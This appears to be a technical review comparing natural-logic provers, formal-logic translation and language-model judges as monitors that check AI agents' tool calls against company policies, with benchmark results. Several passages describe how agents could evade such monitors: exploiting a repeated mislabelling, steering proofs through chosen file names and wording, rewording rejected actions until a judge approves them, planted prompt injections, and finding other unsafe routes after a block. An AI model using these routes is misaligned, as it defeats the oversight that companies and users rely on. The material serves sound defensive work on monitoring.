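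Krishna and colleagues describe three failures, two of which would be serious when checking a policy. In the first, the claim was that the series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", but the evidence described it as a comedy drama. ProoFVer recorded one negation for "neither" and another for "nor". Two negations cancel, so it labelled the claim as supported. Given the rule "The assistant sends neither invoices nor contracts to outsiders", a monitor with this fault could certify an email to an outsider that contained both.

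In another failure, ProoFVer ignored the word "mistakenly" and found support for the claim that a song "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh". It could similarly accept "The refund is mistakenly marked as approved" as proof of approval. The third failure involved a range of years and ended in "not enough information", which is less dangerous than wrongly finding support.

### Valid proofs from wrong relations

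The papers on ProoFVer, QA-NatVer and Zero-NatVer call their proofs faithful, meaning that they show how the system actually reached its verdict. Faithfulness is weaker than soundness. If the model wrongly classifies an outside auditor as an employee, the automaton will correctly derive a conclusion from that error, and the proof will be faithful but wrong. Aly and colleagues warn users not to confuse explainability with correctness.

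The chance of an error also grows with each edit in a proof. If a model labels each edit correctly 97 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four edits in the email proof right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). Aly and colleagues measured 87.8 percent for QA-NatVer, which would lower the chance of getting all four right to 59 percent. To get all four right in 99 percent of such proofs, a model would have to label about 99.75 percent of edits correctly.

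Not every wrong label changes the verdict. If the model labels "emails" and "sends" as equivalent when the right relation is forward entailment, the proof still reaches the contradiction. The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic, because a model that doesn't count customers' invoices as customer records may make that mistake every time invoices come up. Such an error is easier to find and correct than a random one, but an agent that discovers it can exploit it repeatedly.

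People can catch some wrong relations by reading the proof. Krishna and colleagues replaced the symbols with phrases such as "Incomplete Evidence" and asked volunteers to predict ProoFVer's verdict. The volunteers were right 82 percent of the time with the proof and 69 percent with only the evidence. But when the verdict was "not enough information", the proof made almost no difference (67 percent with it, 65 percent without), often because people filled in missing information from their own knowledge. A manager reviewing neutral verdicts could likewise assume that an approval exists because there usually is one.

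### Learning the missing facts

A safer approach is to use machine learning to find facts for the lexicon before the monitor is deployed. *Learning as Abduction* (Abzianidze, 2020) does this for LangPro without a neural network. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. Here the observation is the correct label of a training pair, and the explanation is a set of word relations that would let LangPro prove that label.

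Suppose the training data says that "A hedgehog is cradled by a boy" entails "A young person is holding a small animal". LangPro searches for a counterexample and fails to rule one out, because it doesn't know that boys are young people or that hedgehogs are small animals. The learning program looks at each branch of the tableau that remained open and runs the closing rules backwards, to find the relations that would have closed it. It then chooses among the possible explanations:

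- It rejects relations that conflict with what LangPro already knows or with the sentences themselves.
- It compares nouns only with nouns and verbs only with verbs, so "boy" ≤ "young person" is allowed and "boy" ≤ "young" is not.
- It rejects explanations that do not raise accuracy on the training data as a whole.
- It prefers explanations with fewer relations and fewer words.

The method improved LangPro's accuracy on SICK by 1.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues list the resulting system with a precision of 94.3 percent and a recall of 67.9 percent, which is lower precision and higher recall than LangPro had in 2015. Other changes to LangPro may account for part of the difference, but some loss of precision is to be expected because a relation can explain a label without being true.

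For a company, the training data would be past actions that staff had labelled as violations or as harmless. If someone had marked the email to the auditor as a violation, the program could propose that customers' invoices are customer records. But they might have marked it for another reason, such as the auditor's contract having expired, so staff have to approve each proposed fact before the prover uses it. A language model could propose facts in the same way. With that approval step, the guarantee is as good as the staff's judgement and the prover's rules.

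### Natural logic in training

Researchers have also used natural logic to train networks. Feng and colleagues build its rules into the network. Their model estimates the probability of each relation between aligned words, then applies the projection and join rules to these probabilities. In "All animals outside are eating" and "All cats outside are playing", the model might give "eating" and "playing" a probability of 0.8 for alternation and 0.1 for negation. Under "all", both relations project to alternation, so its probability becomes 0.9. Every step is differentiable (small changes in the inputs change the result smoothly), so training can adjust the word relations using only the labels of whole sentence pairs.

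That is also a weakness, since the model can reach the right label through wrong relations. It could even learn to assign the final answer to the first pair of words and ignore the rest. Feng and colleagues limit this by fixing identical words as equivalent and by excluding negation and cover. They exclude negation because it behaves almost like alternation in the join table and is hard to learn from data that lacks double negatives. But two negations cancel, which two alternations don't, so the model would have trouble with a policy rule such as "No file may leave without encryption."

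Another option is to reward a language model for valid steps. Abzianidze's survey *How often does Natural Logic actually meet Machine Learning?* (2025) lists a 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues that combines natural logic with rewards for generating entailment trees, which show how a conclusion follows from several facts through intermediate steps. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a related method in which a model tries to prove both a statement and its negation and earns rewards when a checker accepts its proofs. If both attempts fail, the method does not treat this as a verified "unknown", for the same reason that a monitor should not treat a neutral verdict as compliance. The checker does not verify every step the model writes in ordinary language.

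Such training may make a model's proofs more reliable on average, but any given proof could be wrong, so the monitor would still need to check each one before releasing the call.

### Rewording

An agent can describe the same action in many ways, so a monitor's verdict should change when the meaning changes and otherwise stay the same. The results on Symmetric FEVER are some evidence that natural logic helps. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, ProoFVer scored 81.7 percent without extra training on that set, while the best purely neural system scored 68.5 percent. After extra training, they scored 85.9 and 85.5 percent respectively, but the neural system's accuracy on the original FEVER had fallen by more than nine points, and ProoFVer's by less than three.

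DeBERTa, a neural network trained on large collections of NLI pairs, scored 83.1 percent on Symmetric FEVER, higher than QA-NatVer with BART0 but lower than QA-NatVer with the stronger Flan-T5.

Krishna and colleagues also measured how often extra evidence wrongly changed a verdict of supported or refuted. It did so in about 6 percent of cases for ProoFVer and 9 to 12 percent for three neural systems. Similarly, harmless details in a long action description could cause a monitor to miss a violation. Templates help here too, because they keep irrelevant text out of the description.

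Natural logic can predict when a verdict should change, which makes it useful for building such tests. Abzianidze's survey includes work by Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), who put related words such as "dog" and "animal" into different contexts. Changing "I saw …" to "I heard …" keeps the position upward, so a model's verdict should stay the same. Changing "I saw …" to "I saw no …" makes the position downward, so the verdict should change. A model can fail by changing its verdict when only the verb changes, or by keeping it when "no" is added. A company could test its monitor with "The assistant sends …", "The assistant uploads …" and "The assistant sends no …".

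The survey also lists NatLogAttack (2023), which uses natural logic to generate sentence pairs that mislead neural NLI models. MERGE, presented at the 2025 NALOMA workshop, tests whether models still solve NLI problems after some words are replaced. Tests like these can reveal weaknesses before an agent does, but a model that passes them may still be misled by other wording.

### From fact verification to policies

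Abzianidze's answer to the question in the survey's title is "fairly often". The survey covers only leading computational linguistics venues since 2023, and three of the six papers it lists from that period are those on QA-NatVer, Zero-NatVer and TabVer, all from the same Cambridge group. Abzianidze hopes that natural logic will soon help to check the output of generative AI and that its tools will become easier to use. Hybrid systems are often hard to install and run, which is why NALOMA invited ready-to-run demonstrations for its 2026 workshop.

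Engineers could turn a fact verifier into a policy monitor by using the action description as the evidence and the rule as the claim. "Refuted" would then mean a violation, "supported" compliance, and "not enough information" a neutral verdict. This mapping is simple, but policy monitoring differs from fact verification in several ways.

A language model's training data probably includes much of Wikipedia, so the model may correctly predict that New Orleans is not in New Jersey. But each company decides for itself whether invoices count as customer records, so the model's answer to that question would be a guess based on what other companies do. The lexicon's entries should therefore take priority over the model's predictions.

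A fact verifier also searches for the evidence most relevant to a claim, and the FEVER systems keep five sentences. A monitor that kept only the five most relevant rules could miss the one that the action breaks, but a policy with a few dozen rules is short enough to check in full. The monitor can then combine the results for each rule with the method TabVer uses for long claims. TabVer splits a claim into parts, then follows a fixed procedure that labels the claim refuted if any part is refuted and supported only if every part is supported.

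Some facts come from several records, such as a refund and its approval. ProoFVer can combine phrases from several sentences if they mention the same person or thing. It was right on 67 percent of the FEVER claims that need more than one sentence, compared with 82 percent of the others. In an office, a refund number could link records more reliably than a name, and a program could match the numbers without a neural network.

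The last difference is that nobody wrote the Wikipedia evidence in FEVER to deceive the verifier. An agent may choose the file names, the text of an email and even the wording of its own account. If these reach the language model that labels the relations, the agent can influence the proof. The model might label a file called "public price list" differently from one called "customer invoices", even if their contents are identical. The monitor should therefore take names from the company's own records and keep the agent's words out of the questions.

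## Two rivals: translating the policy into formal logic, and asking a language model

The hybrids keep the policy's sentences and use a neural network to relate their words. Engineers who build monitors for AI agents usually either translate the policy into a formal language, so that a program can check each action against it, or ask a language model whether the action breaks a rule. Researchers have tested both of these methods on agents with written policies, but they have not tested natural logic this way.

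### The refund rule as a formula

Formalization usually takes three steps. For the rule "Every refund over $500 must be approved by a manager", they could look like this:

1. A language model translates the rule once. In first-order logic, the result might be ∀r (refund(r) ∧ amount(r) > 500 → ∃m (manager(m) ∧ approved(m, r))), which means that for every refund above 500 there is a manager who approved it.
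2. People compare the formula with the rule and correct it.
3. Before each action, a program collects the relevant facts, and a solver works out whether the action would break the rule.

The review can catch a mistake such as "≥ 500" in place of "> 500", and it raises questions that the English rule leaves open. For example, the formula doesn't mention time, so an approval that arrives a week after the payment would satisfy it. The formula also allows managers to approve refunds to themselves.

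In first-order logic, as in natural logic, a missing entry in the approval log doesn't prove that no manager approved the refund. Datalog, a rule language developed for querying databases, instead treats every fact it cannot derive as false. In Datalog the rule could read:

`Deny(a) :- Refund(a), amount(a) > 500, not ApprovedByManager(a).`

The monitor denies action a if all the conditions after ":-" hold, so the missing entry is now enough to stop the payment.

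This treatment of missing facts is safe for approvals but not for every rule. Suppose a rule denies emails to anyone listed as an outsider, and the company's directory has no entry for J. Meyer. Datalog then treats J. Meyer as not being an outsider, so the invoices go out. The rule should instead deny emails to anyone not listed as an employee.

Unlike natural logic provers, solvers can also add up a customer's refunds for the week.

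### Amazon's policy checker

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, presents Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial service from Amazon Web Services. ARc tries to prove that what a chatbot tells people about a policy agrees with the written policy. This is close to what a monitor has to do, though ARc doesn't check tool calls.

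ARc uses a language model to split the policy into passages and translate each one into rules for a solver that handles logic and arithmetic. It then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Experts can read the rules as code, and everyone else can read them as "if … then …" sentences, which a program writes from templates. Reviewers can also run test questions, including some that the solver generates. Reviewing everything can be a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

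When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. By default, ARc continues only if all three translations agree. It then returns "valid" if the policy and the premises entail the conclusion, "invalid" if they contradict it, and "satisfiable" if they do neither. These verdicts correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. ARc returns a separate verdict, "impossible", if the premises contradict the policy.

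An example from An and colleagues shows what the solver adds. A park charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10 percent tax applies to the total. Visitors can cover up to half the price with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using credits caps the discount at 25 percent. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits, but a senior who buys $15 of credits for $9 pays $35.34 in total. ARc found this case and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, asked directly, accepted the chatbot's answer.

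An and colleagues aimed for at least 99 percent "soundness", by which they mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Logicians use the word differently. A checker that never approved anything would score 100 percent, so readers also need to know its recall, which here is the share of valid answers that the checker approves.

The main test ran ARc three times on each of 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. Of those answers, 186 were not valid. Nobody had reviewed the translated policies. ARc's soundness was 99.4 percent, but its recall was only 14.9 percent, and 10 of its 179 approvals were wrong. With a single translation per answer, recall was 28.0 percent, but wrong approvals rose to 27. Requiring translations to agree therefore removed most of the wrong approvals, but also almost half of the right ones.

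ARc proves that actions comply, whereas the earlier estimate for LangPro was based on proving violations. If 100 of 10,000 actions again break a rule, then at the rates in this test ARc would wrongly approve about 2 of the 100 and correctly approve about 1,480 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The other 8,420 harmless actions would need human review, a second attempt or a permissive default. LangPro would miss a third of the violations but delay far fewer harmless actions.

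Human review helped in a small case study on an airline's refund policy. Reviewers spent several hours correcting the translated rules, and recall rose from 25.0 to 45.5 percent. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, but the test had only 18 answers that ARc should have rejected, so the true error rate could still be as high as 15 percent. A third of the test questions were also new to the reviewed version.

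The reviewers ran into the same problem with exceptions that natural logic has. The policy first states that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The translation turned both passages into strict rules that contradicted each other. ARc returned "impossible" for a question about such a passenger and displayed the two rules, so a reviewer could see what to fix.

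### Datalog over a graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks tool calls. An earlier version of the paper called it PCAS, for "policy compiler". FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates Datalog rules over the graph.

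The graph lets FORGE catch the emailed summary of customer records, which a prover misses when it sees one action description at a time. Three rules are enough to stop the email:

`HasRecords(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).`
`HasRecords(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasRecords(d).`
`Deny(a) :- EmailToOutsider(a), HasRecords(a).`

The second rule applies to its own results, so it follows the records through any number of intermediate steps.

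The same rules would block the assistant from emailing a lunch menu if it had already read customer records. FORGE treats each message from a language model as depending on everything in the model's history, so it counts the email as containing those records. Palumbo and colleagues accept such unnecessary dependencies because a missing one could hide a violation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the text that agents read, agents completed 33.2 percent of ordinary tasks under a strict information-flow policy and 62.5 percent under a policy that checked where each argument of a call came from. Without FORGE, they completed 83.7 percent, but 14.1 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with under 1 percent under either policy.

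FORGE caused no such loss on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Average task success for three frontier models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent in the airline domain and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent in retail, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE. The gains were largest on tasks where FORGE had blocked an action, probably because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try again. The median check took less than a millisecond.

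A language model can translate an English policy into Datalog for FORGE, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct. They check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Some airline rules also depend on the conversation. For example, one rule denies a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for them, so a program has to determine from the customer's words whether they did. FORGE applies the rule exactly, but it can't correct a mistake about what the customer asked for.

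### ActGov, Soteria and VeriGuard

In ActGov, a language model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, harmless tasks and past failures, rather than a written policy. A solver then searches all combinations of record values for one that the rules allow but a fixed safety requirement forbids. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on two benchmarks, at most 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3 to 11 percent without a defence. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by up to 17 percentage points. The solver's proof shows that the rules meet the safety requirements, but a company would still have to compare the rules with its own policy.

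Soteria translates written policies into logical formulas. A language model drafts the formulas, and people go through the policy clause by clause to correct them and add what is missing. For each of three domains, this took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 formulas. Across 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues found no violations with Soteria, while the best competing system kept to the rules in 93 percent of tasks. However, they counted violations using the same formulas that Soteria enforces, so the design should produce a score of zero. They also corrected some wrong formulas while auditing the results. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent succeeded on 88 percent of airline tasks using Soteria and 56 percent using the best competitor, partly because Soteria also gives the agent a plan that it has checked in advance. Soteria cost about $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded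 agent.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with conditions the function must meet, and a program verifier then proves that it meets them. The function and the conditions both come from a model's interpretation of the same request, so the proof can succeed even if the model has misunderstood the rule. When the system runs, a language model still fills in the function's arguments from the agent's text. VeriGuard made no errors on a test of access to hospital databases and was right in 95 to 97 percent of cases on a test of rules for web agents.

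*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount that people have to review. In one version of the system, a model writes a formal specification of the policy, a program that checks the specification, and a proof that the program and the specification always agree. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof, so people only need to read the specification. They still have to decide whether it matches the English, which is the hardest part.

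Blocking violations does not guarantee that an agent will finish its task. Dantas and colleagues cite a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The results for FORGE and Soteria are better, possibly because both give the agent something it can use after a block. A natural logic monitor could do this too, by returning the sentence in the proof that contradicts the rule.

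### When the translation is wrong

A solver proves statements about formulas, so if the policy is mistranslated, a correct proof may not show that an action complies with it. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures are for one kind of formal language, and they rate the certainty of most evidence in this field as very low.

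*In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) contains the best-known argument for natural logic here. Noble and colleagues asked Zephyr, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, to translate pairs of sentences into first-order logic and then label each pair. They also gave the formulas to a theorem prover to label. On pairs about comparisons, the model recognised 71.4 percent of entailments and 94.9 percent of contradictions. Working from the model's formulas, the prover could derive only 8.2 percent of the entailments and found none of the contradictions.

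The formulas often shared nothing that a proof could use. A model might translate the rule about customer records with the predicate `SendsRecordsOutside` and the action description with `EmailsInvoices`. A proof can connect the two predicates only if another formula relates them.

One exception was pairs about negation, where the prover found 98.9 percent of contradictions and the model found 60.0 percent. Writing formulas also tended to improve the model's own answers, even though the formulas were poor. On pairs about quantifiers, the share of contradictions the model recognized rose from 3.5 to 82.5 percent, but its accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 96.9 to 29.2 percent because it reported relations where there were none.

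Noble and colleagues suggest that natural logic may be a promising output format for language models because it is close to natural language, but they did not test this. The idea is plausible, since a model that keeps the original words doesn't have to invent matching predicates. But the model can still relate those words incorrectly, as ProoFVer's errors showed.

Zephyr is also far behind current models. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, tested five newer ones, most of them small and cheap, on logic problems in English. In their own method, a model writes a proof in English, and a theorem prover checks each step after a separate translation. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models:

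| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| model answers directly | 80.0% | 65.4% | 83.2% |
| prover works from a translation of the whole problem | 77.5% | 71.5% | 97.2% |
| prover checks each step separately | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% |

Translating everything at once works very well on ProofWriter, which uses program-generated sentences. On FOLIO, which people wrote in more varied English, it does slightly worse than asking the model directly. Company policies are closer to FOLIO in this respect. Checking one step at a time helps because a bad translation then affects only that step.

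The prover corrected a wrong "uncertain" 326 times and replaced a correct "uncertain" with a wrong answer 19 times, but it did not change the model's confident verdicts. A monitor built this way would release a call without a proof whenever the model gave a confident verdict that the call complied.

Of the 52 times that the prover changed "uncertain" to a wrong label, 41 came from formulas that contradicted each other. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so the prover could prove whichever answer it tried first. Similarly, if a policy is translated into contradictory rules, a solver could certify any action as compliant unless something checks for contradictions first, as ARc does. MacCartney's edit method avoids this danger, as it does when obligations conflict.

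Rewording is also a problem for translation into logic. The prover rejected 2.8 percent of steps that applied the simplest rule of logic, which derives "q" from "if p then q" and "p", but between 21.5 and 28.7 percent of steps that reworded something or combined several inferences. The translation has to give "the client's bills" and "the customer's invoices" the same predicate, though a person may see at once that they are the same thing.

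These results probably exaggerate the problem for a policy monitor. In the tests, a model translates every new sentence, as ARc does with every answer. A monitor for tool calls needs only a few dozen rules translated, which people can review once, and it can read most of the facts about an action directly from the call. The same is true of natural logic with templates, so natural logic has less of an advantage here than the tests suggest.

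### Checking a translation against the grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a parser to find mistranslations. Its program derives the possible readings of a sentence from a hand-written grammar of English and converts each into first-order logic. The program accepts a language model's formula if a solver proves the formula equivalent to one of the readings. If the grammar can't handle the sentence or the search is incomplete, the program makes no decision.

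The program's verdicts on formulas written by three small language models matched the reference answers at least 99.7 percent of the time on all four benchmarks. When Clark and Katz answered logic questions only if the program had accepted every formula involved, all the answers were right. But one unaccepted formula blocks a whole problem, so the system answered only 25.5 percent of the questions on ProofWriter, 56.7 percent on PrOntoQA and 70.2 percent on RuleTaker.

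The language models were bad at detecting incorrect translations. Clark and Katz wrote 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of them with one deliberate mistake, such as a reversed implication. The best of the three models accepted 98.8 percent of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9 percent of the wrong ones. Larger models will probably do better, but a company shouldn't let a model approve a translated policy without evidence that it detects such mistakes.

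Like natural logic, FOL-Proof depends on a parser and has trouble with ambiguity. It accepts "No manager approved the refund" as a reading of "Some manager did not approve the refund", because the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence, although few people would understand it that way. It also requires the formula's predicates to match the words of the sentence, and does not recognise synonyms. A company could still use a program like this to flag suspicious rules for human review.

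### Asking a language model for the verdict

A language-model judge reads the policy and the proposed action and decides whether they conflict. It doesn't need a translation, a lexicon or templates. It can also apply vague rules, such as the airline's ban on subjective recommendations, which neither a solver nor a natural logic prover can apply without help.

An and colleagues compared ARc with language models that judged the same 563 answers directly:

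| Checker | Wrong approvals (of 558 chances) | Precision of approvals | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| three judges must agree | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | 92.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 92.7% | 55.0% |

With extended thinking, the judge approved almost four times as many valid answers as ARc, and its approvals were nearly as likely to be right. But it approved 8.8 percent of the answers it should have rejected, compared with 1.8 percent for ARc. The judge is therefore more useful when an agent rarely breaks rules, but it will let a bad action through much sooner than ARc if an attacker keeps submitting them.

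An and colleagues also had a model rewrite rejected answers using the checker's feedback, up to ten times. For 14 of the questions, the documents contained no answer, so the checker should never have approved one. ARc eventually approved answers to 1 of the 14, three judges who had to agree approved 9, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a single judge approved all 14. The sample is small and the single judge is an old model, but the result suggests that agents could get a prohibited action approved by rewording it repeatedly. The test didn't measure how often a judge changes its verdict when only the wording changes, so a company would have to test that separately.

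On tool calls, judges have had mixed results. He and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails, which asks a language model about each action before it runs. The judge was the same model as the agent. The table shows the average share of tasks without a violation for four models:

| Benchmark | No monitor | Language-model judge | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 65.5% | 70.0% | 100% |
| τ²-bench retail | 88.2% | 89.0% | 100% |
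| Toolathlon | 51.2% | 72.7% | 100% |

The judge barely helped with the customer-service policies. Claude Opus 4.6 made 11 violations on the airline tasks both with and without it. A model that misreads a rule when acting as an agent may well misread it when acting as a judge, so a company might do better with a different model in each role. On Toolathlon, which tests long office tasks, the judge prevented many violations, but agents completed fewer tasks. The judge changed the cost per airline task by −8 to +16 percent, so it was much cheaper than Soteria. Counting violations with Soteria's formulas may have put the judge at a disadvantage, since it worked from the English policy and could reasonably have read some clauses differently.

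Miculicich and colleagues asked four language models directly whether an agent's actions complied with its security policy, and no attack succeeded. However, agents completed fewer tasks with this kind of judge than with VeriGuard (40.2 percent compared with 63.3 percent when the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash). Much of this gap may have nothing to do with formal verification. Agents completed 44.6 percent of tasks when VeriGuard only halted the offending tool, and 63.3 percent when it also reported the broken rule to the agent and prompted it for a new plan. A monitor with a language-model judge could give the same feedback just as well.

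The kind of judge made a large difference on the two tests of access rules. In the test for web agents, Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise generally unsafe content, caught only 13 percent of the forbidden actions. AGrail, which uses GPT-4o and builds up its own list of checks, caught 98 percent. Its overall accuracy was 98.4 percent, compared with 95.1 percent for VeriGuard using the same model. A model trained only on general safety won't enforce a company's rules, but a judge that applies task-specific rules can match formally verified code when the rules are simple.

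Even an accurate judge does not prove its verdicts. It can explain them, but an explanation may contain the same kind of plausible mistake as the two Claude models' reasoning about the park. The judge may also read text written by the agent or an attacker, which can influence the verdict directly. Such text can give a solver false facts, but it cannot make the solver ignore a rule.

### Choosing between the three

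All three methods fail if the monitor has a false picture of the action. They differ in what else can go wrong:

| | Natural logic | Formalization | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must trust | the parser or templates, the arrows, and the relations between words | the translated rules, the facts supplied to the solver, and the solver | the model, and its resistance to misleading text |
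| Which rules it covers | mostly prohibitions and simple requirements that depend on "no", "every" and the meaning of nouns and verbs | also arithmetic, deadlines, sequences and data flow, but vague words only with outside help | any rule, including vague ones |
| What an error looks like | often a neutral verdict because a fact is missing, sometimes a valid proof from a false fact | a mistranslated rule that gives the same wrong verdict every time | a convincing but wrong answer, which may change on the next attempt |
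| Whether a person can read the proof | yes, if the prover writes its steps as sentences | specialists can, and others need a translation back into English | there is no proof, only an explanation |

Formalization is the best choice for most rules about payments, deletions and access. The tool's arguments already contain the amount, the file or the user, so the check requires little interpretation. People can review a few dozen formulas in a few hours, and each check can then take less than a millisecond. Formalization can also handle the refund that the assistant splits in two and the customer records that turn up in a summary, if somebody has written a rule for them.

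A language model judge is useful for the remaining questions, such as whether an email's tone is appropriate or whether a complaint justifies a goodwill payment. It can also flag problems that no rule mentions. For actions that are hard to undo, the company can let the judge block or escalate but not approve, so that the judge's error cannot authorize an action.

Natural logic is most useful when a policy's difficulty lies in its vocabulary. A formal translation fixes its predicates in advance, so ARc cannot translate an answer that uses a concept missing from its list of variables. An and colleagues found that revising the translated policy helped more in such cases than rewriting the answer. A natural logic prover can often handle a new phrase through grammar alone, inferring, for example, that "unpaid invoices from last year" are invoices. Staff who can't read code can also follow each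 step of its proofs, whereas ARc's "if … then …" sentences make only the rules readable.

Natural logic could also help test a formalized policy before the company relies on it. A prover can start from "No agent sends customer records to anyone outside the company" and derive many narrower prohibitions, such as "No agent emails two customers' invoices to an outside auditor." Staff could confirm that they agree with a sample of these, and engineers could run the prohibited tool calls through the formal monitor. If the monitor allowed the email to the auditor, there would be a mistake in the translation or the company's records.
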